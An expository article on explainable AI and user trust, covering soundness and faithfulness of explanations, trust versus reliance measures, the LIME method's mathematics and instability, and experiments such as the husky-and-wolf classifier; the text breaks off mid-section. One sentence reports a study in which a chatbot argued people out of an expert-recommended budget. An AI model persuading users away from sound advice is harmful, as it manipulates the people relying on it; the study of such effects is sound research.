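# How the Quality of an AI System's Explanations Affects Trust in the System

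## What it means to trust a model, a prediction or an explanation

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. A credit model may list the entries in an applicant's file that lowered the score, and a chatbot may write out its reasoning before it recommends a treatment. People deciding whether to trust such a system can judge it by how often its answers have been right or by whether its reasons make sense to them. Trust based on the reasons is called explanation-based trust. It has its own risks, because an explanation can be inaccurate, leave out what mattered or include more detail than anyone can follow.

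### The flu case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a medical example. A model predicts from a patient's record that the patient has flu. A separate program then highlights the symptoms that influenced the prediction. Sneezing and headache counted towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor compares this list with what she knows about flu and decides whether to act on the prediction.

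The software is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which the same paper introduced. It produces a local explanation, which covers why this patient got this label, not how the model treats patients in general. The explanation is also post-hoc, meaning that a separate step generates it after the prediction. By contrast, current language models often produce a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its final answer.

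Ribeiro and his co-authors distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Trusting a model usually includes trust in its accuracy, the belief that its outputs are mostly correct. The flu case also involves trust in the explanation, because the doctor may or may not believe that sneezing and headache truly and adequately explain why the model predicted flu.

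A person can trust a model, a prediction or an explanation without trusting the other two. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, note that users can trust a model independently of whether they trust its individual predictions. A doctor may trust a model in general but overrule its prediction of flu because the patient has just mentioned hay fever. She may accept the prediction only because she had already reached the same diagnosis herself. Or she may believe that the explanation gives the model's real reasons, and reject the prediction because those reasons are bad.

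In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an AI adviser's recommendation from its reasons. They measured the personal values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option, for instance telling someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the money will help the children.

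Participants chose to consult this last adviser most often, in 40% of choices, about ten percentage points more than the adviser with the favoured decision but the wrong reasons. When they considered the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one with both the favoured decision and the favoured reasons. The share choosing no adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting the AI act on their behalf. So people weigh reasons separately from answers, and how much weight they give them depends on what they want the system for. However, the dilemmas had no correct answers, and people can agree with an adviser's reasons without knowing whether those reasons produced its answer.

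### Soundness, completeness and intelligibility

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) takes two terms from formal logic to describe the quality of explanations. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"). Many later papers call this "fidelity" or "faithfulness". Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). For a local explanation, which explains a single output, completeness is how much it covers of what produced that output. Intelligibility, which Ribeiro and his co-authors call interpretability, is how easily the intended reader can understand and use the explanation.

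Suppose the flu model adds up weights for forty entries in the patient's record. An explanation that lists three symptoms with their correct weights is sound and intelligible but incomplete. That may be harmless if the other thirty-seven entries have little effect on the prediction. But if the patient's ID number has the largest weight, the list misleads the doctor even though every item on it is true. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier case in which patient IDs correlated heavily with the outcome in the training and validation data, so a model could score well by using them.

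A printout of all forty weights would be sound and complete but of little use at a patient's bedside. A rule such as "sneezing plus headache means flu" is easy to read but unsound, because the model contains no such rule. (Kulesza and his co-authors give nearly the same example of reduced soundness, in which a set of rules stands in for additive weights.) Intelligibility also depends on the reader. Ribeiro's paper suggests that machine learning practitioners may be able to understand a small Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, while laypeople may prefer a few weighted features.

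An explanation can rarely be completely faithful to a model unless it describes the model in full, and a doctor cannot read a full description of a complex model. Some tension between faithfulness and readability therefore seems unavoidable. Ribeiro and his co-authors respond by asking for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match how the model behaves on cases close to the one being explained.

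A reader can judge intelligibility directly, but not soundness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish soundness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is sound, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. For example, a text generator trained on doctors' notes to write reasons for the flu model's predictions would mention fever and aching muscles regardless of what the model had used. For current language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise describes explanations that are fluent and persuasive yet miss the computations that led to the output. Researchers can test for this only through proxies, whose results may differ between tasks and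 models.

### What to trust in each case

If a flu model is accurate and its explanation is sound, a doctor can trust both the prediction and the list of symptoms that explains it. If the symptoms also make medical sense, she has some reason to expect the model to stay accurate for new patients.

Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A well-informed user should believe this explanation and therefore stop trusting the classifier on any text that lacks this pattern.

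If the model is accurate but the explanation is unsound, the doctor should trust the prediction as far as the model's record supports it and ignore the reasons given. It would be a mistake to use those reasons for anything else, such as guessing whether the model would work at another hospital. Once she knows the explanation is unsound, she also shouldn't treat implausible reasons as evidence against the model.

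An inaccurate model deserves little trust overall, but a sound explanation of it does deserve trust and can show where the model is usable. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a two-way classifier that is right only half the time, and an explanation that reveals a consistent bias that makes the classifier more reliable on some types of case. If the flu model is right for most adults and wrong for most children, the doctor can use it for adults. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong, which can't be done from an average score.

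When the model is inaccurate and the explanation is unsound, a user should trust neither, and a convincing explanation does the most harm in this case. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unsound explanation may be the worst case.

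In practice, it is hard to know which of these situations one is in, and seeing users make better decisions does not settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool than without it, because nicer-looking explanations would accompany correct answers. Yet the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

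### When trust is warranted

Trust is an attitude of the user, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) criticize the literature because it often confuses the two. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system or output is. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, sets out the possibilities in a two-by-two table: trust is warranted only if the system is trustworthy, and distrust only if it is not.

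Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts the flu model because its screen looks professional. A well-funded project may well have produced both a good screen and a good model, so trusting the model may never cause her problems. But she would trust it just as much if someone secretly made it worse, so her trust is unwarranted under this definition. This suggests that researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

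They name two legitimate sources of trust. Patients, for example, may trust a doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses or because she cites respectable studies for her claims. To trust a model for its reasoning, a user must understand how it actually reasons and find that this fits their prior views of good reasoning. A layperson with no views on how to diagnose flu cannot gain trust this way, however simple the model is.

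A user who has expectations about the output or the reasons for it may meet an expectation mismatch, a conflict between those expectations and what the system shows. For example, a doctor may expect the explanation to list fever but find an ID number instead. Her trust will probably fall, and whether it should depends on the soundness of the explanation. If the model really uses the ID number, the loss of trust is warranted, but if the explanation tool made a mistake and the model uses fever, she has lost trust in a good model without good reason.

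A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust in it. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reports research in which explanations of low-quality models reduced trust and acceptance by exposing the models' weaknesses. Yet Visser and her co-authors find that many studies assume explanations ought to increase trust. Miller objects that a difference in trust scores between explanation methods is meaningless unless the experimenters know how trustworthy the model was. He wants them to vary the model's quality deliberately and check that trust rises and falls with it.

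### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire in which people rate how far they trust the system. Miller calls this perceived trust, as opposed to demonstrated trust, which people show through their actions. In the "trust fall" game he describes, participants get to know a machine and then choose between relying on its answers and solving the problems themselves. Such a choice demonstrates trust only if something is at stake. For example, a doctor who has already diagnosed flu, and would prescribe the same treatment whatever the model predicted, is not trusting the model.

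Most behavioural measures record reliance, which means acting on a system's output, regardless of whether one says one trusts it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, people made a decision on their own, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. For example, a doctor might judge whether each of twenty patients has flu, before and after seeing the model's prediction.

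| Doctor's first answer | Model's prediction | Patients | Doctor's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | Right for all 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Wrong for all 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Right for 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Right for 1 |

Her final answers match the model's for 18 of the 20 patients, an agreement fraction of 90%. She first disagreed with the model on 8 patients and switched to its answer on 6 of them, a switch fraction of 75%. Both figures suggest strong trust, but they don't show whether that trust was wise. Because neither measure requires a correct answer, they can be useful where none exists. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a chatbot argued that a budget recommended by experts was too high, and the researchers counted how many people switched to rejecting the budget.

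Overreliance means accepting outputs that are wrong. The model was wrong about 6 patients and the doctor ended up agreeing with it on 5 of them, but she had made 3 of those 5 mistakes before she saw the prediction. A newer approach, which Raees and Papangelis trace to 2023, therefore looks only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's. Among these, the doctor switched to the model's answer in 4 of the 5 cases where it was right, and kept her own in 1 of the 3 where she was right. She takes good advice but is poor at resisting bad advice, which her overall accuracy doesn't show. It rose from 12 patients to 14, the same number the model would have got right alone.

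Questionnaires and behaviour also often disagree, as they did in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). One reason is that questionnaires usually measure an overall impression, while reliance is a decision about one case. That decision also depends on how confident people are in their own judgment and what alternatives they have, according to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health questions and language models. Convenience also affects reliance. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI and rated them higher as sources of knowledge, but they met social barriers to consulting them and relied on AI more.

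An explanation can change how much people say they trust a system without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) presents an interface that splits a language model's answer about research papers into separate claims, matches each claim to the papers and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Compared with an interface that only highlighted source passages, it significantly lowered people's reported trust in the model but did not significantly change their reliance on the model.

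## How LIME explains a single prediction, and what it leaves out

LIME changes an input in many small ways and records how the classifier's output changes. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it works on any classifier, such as a random forest or a neural network. LIME then fits a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around that one input. The explanation consists of the simpler model's weights, not a description of the classifier itself. How much users should trust those weights depends on how well the simpler model matches the classifier and on what it leaves out to stay simple.

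### The procedure

Suppose a classifier reads a film review and outputs a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the review is positive. To explain the score of one review, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of the review, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy that lacks one word counts for a lot, and a copy that lacks most of its words counts for little.
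4. It picks the K words that best account for the changes in the score, where K is a limit that someone has chosen in advance.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using only those K words. Each word gets a number, which is positive if the word's presence tends to raise the score and negative if it tends to lower it.

The words and their numbers are the explanation. The classifier may use features that no reader could interpret, such as word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. LIME still explains the score in terms of words, because words are what it switched on and off. For images, it uses superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys them out instead of deleting them.

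Running the classifier so many times takes up most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

### The objective

Ribeiro and his co-authors define the explanation of an input x as the solution to an optimisation problem:

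ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, and f(x) is its score for the class in question. G is a family of simple models, such as all linear models or all short decision trees, and g is one member of it. πₓ measures closeness to x. L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood that πₓ defines, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means the g that makes the sum in brackets smallest, and ξ(x) is that g.

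For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears in two forms: z is the version that the classifier reads, and z′ is a string of ones and zeros that records which words are still there. The difference f(z) − g(z′) is therefore the gap between the classifier's score for a copy and the simple model's guess at that score. Closeness follows an exponential kernel:

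πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between a copy and the original input, usually cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The original input is at distance zero, so its weight is 1. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and a copy at 2σ has a weight of about 0.02.

Ribeiro and his co-authors set Ω to zero if the explanation uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. It then recalculates the weights of the chosen words by ordinary least squares.

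The objective trades soundness against simplicity. L is small when the explanation is sound near x, and Ω is small when the explanation is short, a rough proxy for intelligibility. With a hard limit, whoever picks K decides this tradeoff in advance, and LIME then looks for the soundest explanation of that length. K also limits completeness by design, because the explanation omits every word beyond the K chosen ones, even words that affect the score. Ribeiro and his co-authors suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they used fixed values and left the choice of K to future work.

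### A worked example: "not good"

A review contains the words "not" and "good", and the classifier scores it as follows, where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if LIME has deleted it:

score = 0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.7 × not × good

The classifier has sensibly learned that "good" is a positive word unless "not" comes with it, and that "not" means nothing by itself. With two words there are only four possible copies, which can have equal weight for simplicity. The table compares the classifier's scores with the best linear fit for K = 2 and for K = 1.

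| Words present | Classifier's score | Linear fit, K = 2 | Linear fit, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| "good" only | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| "not" only | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.35 |

The K = 2 fit is 0.675 + 0.05 × good − 0.35 × not, so the user would see "good" with +0.05 and "not" with −0.35. The +0.05 is an average of two opposite effects. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" is present. The review contains "not", so deleting "good" raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, while a user who relied on the explanation would expect the score to fall slightly.

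With K = 1, the explanation contains only "not", with a weight of −0.35. On its own, "not" leaves the score at 0.5, but a reader of this explanation would naturally conclude that the classifier treats it as a negative word. LIME's objective does little to discourage this, because dropping "good" raises the sum of squared errors only from 0.1225 to 0.125.

The equal weights in the example simplify what LIME does. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that the text version first draws how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, then draws which words, and then weights the copies by how close they are to the original review. The simplification makes little difference to the example. For a long review and a very wide kernel, the paper's formulas divide the effect of a two-word combination about equally between the two words, which again gives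 +0.05 and −0.35.

A narrower kernel puts more weight on copies that keep most of the review, usually including "not", so the number for "good" falls from +0.05 through zero towards −0.3. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar sign change in a real document, where the word "came" had a negative influence with a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. LIME's default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. Whether a word counts for or against a prediction can therefore depend on the kernel width, which the reader of the explanation never sees.

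### What a linear explanation cannot express

The "not good" case shows a limit that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also noted that the features used in an explanation can be too limited to account for a prediction. For example, no list of superpixels can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

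They proposed measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the worked example, the K = 2 fit accounts for only about half of the variation in the classifier's scores, so a user who saw that result would have reason not to rely on the +0.05. Fits this poor also occur in practice. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. The linear models accounted for between 22% and 57% of the variation on average, depending on how the researchers divided the page into regions.

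A few months after the original paper, LIME's inventors criticized the method themselves in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Even when a linear explanation is sound near the input, they wrote, the reader can't tell how far from the input it still holds. Suppose a model predicts that someone earns less than $50,000, and LIME lists the weights of education and a few other features. The reader may well apply the same weights to the next person, for whom they could be wrong.

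Their alternative was the anchor, an if-then rule that states when it applies. If an input meets the rule's conditions, the prediction stays the same with high probability, typically 95%, however the rest of the input changes. For the income model, one anchor was that a person with no education beyond high school almost always gets the lower prediction. In the film review example, if scores of 0.5 and above count as positive, the anchor for the negative label contains both "not" and "good", including the word that the K = 1 explanation left out, because deleting either word flips the label.

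Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with linear explanations on income data and hospital readmission data. They simulated a user who sees one explanation and applies it to new cases. When both kinds of explanation covered the same share of cases, anchors predicted the model's behaviour more accurately. Linear explanations come with no stated scope, so the researchers had to invent a cut-off distance for them. Both datasets also suited anchors, because a couple of simple rules described the models' behaviour on most inputs.

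### Choosing explanations to represent a whole model

A user who wants to judge a whole model needs to see more than one explanation but won't read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a selection method called submodular pick, or SP-LIME. Given a budget B, the number of explanations the user is willing to look at, SP-LIME tries to choose explanations that together cover the features the model uses most, without repeating one another.

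SP-LIME first runs LIME on every available input and records the absolute weight of each feature in each explanation. The importance of a feature is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all inputs, so a feature that appears in many explanations scores highly. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once. SP-LIME starts with the explanation that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage most.

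Suppose that "Posting" has a weight of 1 in nine explanations of a newsgroup classifier, "God" in four and "Bible" in one. Each word's importance is the square root of its total weight, which gives 3, 2 and 1. The greedy procedure first picks an explanation containing "Posting" and "God", which adds 5 to the coverage. Another explanation with the same two words would add nothing, so the procedure next picks the one with "Bible", which adds 1. Finding the best possible set is computationally intractable, but the greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the maximum coverage.

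Ribeiro and his co-authors then tested whether such selections help people tell a better classifier from a worse one. But SP-LIME's summary of a model can be no more complete than the explanations it selects from. A feature that K keeps out of every explanation has an importance of zero, so it has no effect on which explanations SP-LIME selects. Because SP-LIME uses absolute weights, it also treats a word that counts for a class in one text and against it in another as the same in both, so the user may see only one of these effects. The 2016 version did not cover images, because a superpixel in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

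### Does LIME find the features a model really uses?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's soundness on classifiers simple enough that a person could see the right explanation by inspecting them. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten features. They then measured the share of those features that LIME's explanations recovered, which averaged over 90% for both types of classifier on both sets of reviews.

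The alternatives did worse. One method approximated the classifier across all inputs instead of near the review being explained, and its recall was low. Another removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed. It performed particularly badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features in simple models, but the test was lenient in two ways. K was also ten, so the explanation always had room for every feature the classifier had used, and the test did not cover cases where a classifier uses more than K features. Recall ignores the size and sign of the weights. In the "not good" example, the K = 2 explanation would score 100% because it names both words that matter, even though the weight for "good" has the wrong sign.

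Mardaoui and Garreau reached a similarly favourable result mathematically. For example, they proved that if a classifier outputs 1 when a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", LIME gives large positive weights to those three words and weights near zero to the rest. For linear classifiers, the weight LIME gives a word is roughly proportional to the word's contribution to the score. However, their analysis leaves out the step that selects K features, and they had not yet extended it to more complex models.

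LIME does less well on neural networks. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) trained small networks on 16 tabular datasets, including credit approvals and medical charges, and explained ten predictions from each, using at most five features. In all 160 cases, LIME's linear model gave a different value from the prediction it was meant to explain, just as the K = 2 fit above gives the full review 0.375 instead of 0.2. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average gap for each dataset ranged from 0.03 to 0.78. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was more than half the distance between the two classes.

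Koriche and colleagues propose a rival method that forces the linear model to match the prediction exactly, so they have an interest in this criterion. LIME was designed to fit the samples around a prediction, and it often fitted them slightly better than their method did. Still, a person asking why an applicant got a particular score would reasonably assume that the listed weights add up to roughly that score. Taking more samples did not fix the mismatch between LIME's linear model and the prediction.

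### Variation between runs

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and his co-authors described the method as fairly robust to this sampling noise because it weights the samples by their closeness to the original text, but later work has not generally supported this claim.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same inputs and recorded the top features each time. They built artificial data with eight features, divided it into six regions and made three features decisive in each region. They then trained tree-based models on it and explained one point per region. The selected features varied from run to run. More worryingly, in some regions LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions from one another rather than those that mattered locally.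 For one such point, LIME selected the true local features again when it sampled from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide.

LIME's explanations were stable in other cases. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, it kept returning "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race, age and number of prior offences. The researchers called these explanations trustworthy, partly because they were so consistent. This claim goes beyond the evidence. Repeated runs show how much the sampling affects the explanations, but a method can give the same wrong answer every time, as the researchers' own artificial data suggest.

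*S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on a single case from a breast cancer dataset, with five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and the other two varied from run to run. A doctor who saw only one run could not tell which of the five to discount. Larger samples make the explanations more stable, but it is hard to know in advance how large they need to be.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced much of the instability on images to the weighting that was supposed to prevent it. For an image with 20 superpixels and LIME's default kernel width for images, a typical copy has half the superpixels greyed out and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy with only one greyed out has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about two in every 100,000 copies are that close to the original. Almost all the samples therefore have almost no effect on the explanation. It depends on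 the few that happen to be close to the original and on the regression's regularisation term, which pulls every coefficient towards zero. On one image, two runs with 16,384 samples each gave explanations whose overlap was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to draw close copies from the start instead of drawing distant ones and then ignoring them. They prove that this converges on the same explanation as LIME with far fewer samples. This makes LIME more repeatable, but by itself it doesn't make the final explanation sounder.

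*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogued nearly fifty variants of LIME, about twenty of which address stability, and found no agreed standard for evaluating them. Half of the surveyed work came without usable code, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME, so it is unclear which variant is best. Instability was still the most frequent criticism of LIME according to *Green LIME* (2025), and *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists it alongside the difficulty of choosing a kernel width.

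One workaround is to run LIME repeatedly. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran it 20 times for each case, which at least shows which features recur. Another workaround is to fix the random seed, so that the computer makes the same "random" deletions every time. This removes the variation, but the user loses the only visible sign that different deletions would have given different reasons.

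How much LIME's explanations vary between runs seems to depend heavily on the setting. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images produced similar rankings of the ten most important superpixels, with an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME was more stable there than the two modified versions tested. For scanned documents, Telnoff and colleagues found rank correlations between runs of 0.43 and 0.79 with two standard ways of forming superpixels, 0.93 when each region was a block of text, and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid.

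The most stable of these explanations were not the soundest, since masking the regions that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence faster with text blocks than with the grid. The classifier had learned to rely on identification codes printed on the pages, much as a medical model might rely on patient IDs. LIME exposed this shortcut when the regions followed the layout of the page but often obscured it when they were ordinary superpixels. The choice of regions could therefore affect whether users saw good reason to withdraw their trust, even with the same classifier and explanation method.

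## What Ribeiro's experiments show about explanations and trust

In a 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in three experiments with people and two with simulated users. Four of the five examined whether explanations help someone spot an untrustworthy model or improve it. The other tested trust in single predictions, but only with simulated users.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

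The newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" did well on held-out posts, but those posts came from the same newsgroups as the training data and shared their quirks. In *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a 2016 Data Skeptic podcast interview, Ribeiro mentions a man called Keith, whose name appeared in 12% of the atheism posts and none of the Christianity posts. A classifier that treats "Keith" as a sign of atheism will do well on this dataset, but the name won't help it on other data.

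Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how well the classifier worked on other data. They also trained a second version after removing many of the features that would not generalise.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier has the better test score but does worse on new pages. The researchers showed both classifiers' explanations side by side to crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw six posts, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

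Each of the four settings had 100 workers. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method that removes influential words one at a time, and the posts were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's selection procedure. Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in every setting. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better when SP-LIME had chosen the posts.

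This is good evidence that explanations can lead people to rightly prefer the classifier with the worse accuracy record. It is harder to say how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw the posts and predictions without them. Ribeiro and his co-authors do cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed the problem.

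The workers also had to choose one classifier, so their choices don't show how much they trusted either one. A worker who distrusted both would have given the same answer as one who trusted the cleaned classifier completely. Distrusting both would have been justified. There were equal numbers of pages on each subject, so guessing would score about 50%. The original classifier did only slightly better than that, and the cleaned one was wrong on almost a third of the pages.

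### Removing bad words

In the next experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers in the first round. Five workers then repaired each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

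Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in total. Workers removed 200 words on average when SP-LIME chose the posts, against 157 when the posts were random, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of those 200 words, at least half of the workers selected 174, and all of them selected 68.

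The experiment supports the soundness of LIME's explanations, although it did not measure trust. If LIME had listed words the classifier ignored, deleting them would have had little effect. The task suited laypeople, who can easily see that a name or an email header has nothing to do with religion. They might do much worse with a list of blood test results.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro says in the Data Skeptic interview that the third experiment was meant to recreate an old classroom story, which may not be true. In the story, a system seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to recognize the time of day the photographs were taken. He thought developers who want a model to work will readily invent good reasons for its success.

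Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The 27 participants had graduate-level training in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned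 snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The loss of trust was warranted because the classifier relied on snow, which has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf. It would fail on wolves photographed in a forest. Participants also seem to have changed their minds for the right reason, since at least 13 of them mentioned snow only after seeing the explanations. But at least one person must have mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

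The design has two weaknesses apart from the small sample. First, everyone saw the bare predictions before the explanations, and no control group looked at the bare predictions twice. Some of the change may have come from a second look, or from the question about how the classifier worked, which could have prompted people to examine the backgrounds. Second, no one judged a good classifier. If explanations simply made people more suspicious of any model, trust in this one would have fallen too. Varying the model's quality, as Miller proposed, would have distinguished general suspicion from a reaction to this classifier's flaws.

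*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study with a control group and both good and bad models. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The bad classifiers relied on a signal the researchers had planted in the training images. Participants saw either no explanations or one of three kinds: heat maps of important pixels, scores for the importance of human-defined concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

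Among participants who were not warned about planted signals, the median rating of the bad classifiers was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the researchers found that participants did not conclusively reject the bad classifiers. Among warned participants, only those shown concept scores rejected the bad classifiers, with a median rating of 2. Influential training images also lowered unwarned participants' median rating of the good classifiers from 4 to 3, so participants may have become more suspicious in general.

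Adebayo and colleagues' study suggests that the husky experiment was an easy case, though it doesn't directly contradict the husky result because it did not test LIME. They advise that heat maps can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user already suspects that signal, picks an image that contains it and asks for an explanation of the class it is tied to. The husky in snow that the classifier labelled "wolf" met the last two conditions, and 12 of the 27 participants had already thought of snow. There is much weaker evidence that explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspects.

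Explanations may contain the necessary information in a form people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a trained classifier could determine from heat maps, with extremely high certainty, whether an image model depended on a spurious signal. This worked even for images that lacked the signal, whose heat maps showed nothing obvious to a person.

### Simulated users

To test trust in individual predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues used a program in place of people. They returned to the book and DVD reviews and marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy, much as a real user might distrust email headers. An "oracle" with access to the classifier then removed these features from each review. It labelled the original prediction untrustworthy if the classifier's prediction changed, and trustworthy otherwise.

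The simulated user judged each prediction by its explanation alone. With LIME, it removed any untrustworthy words from the linear model and distrusted the prediction if this changed the linear model's output. The researchers then compared the user's decisions with the oracle's labels. Precision is the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy, and recall is the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted.

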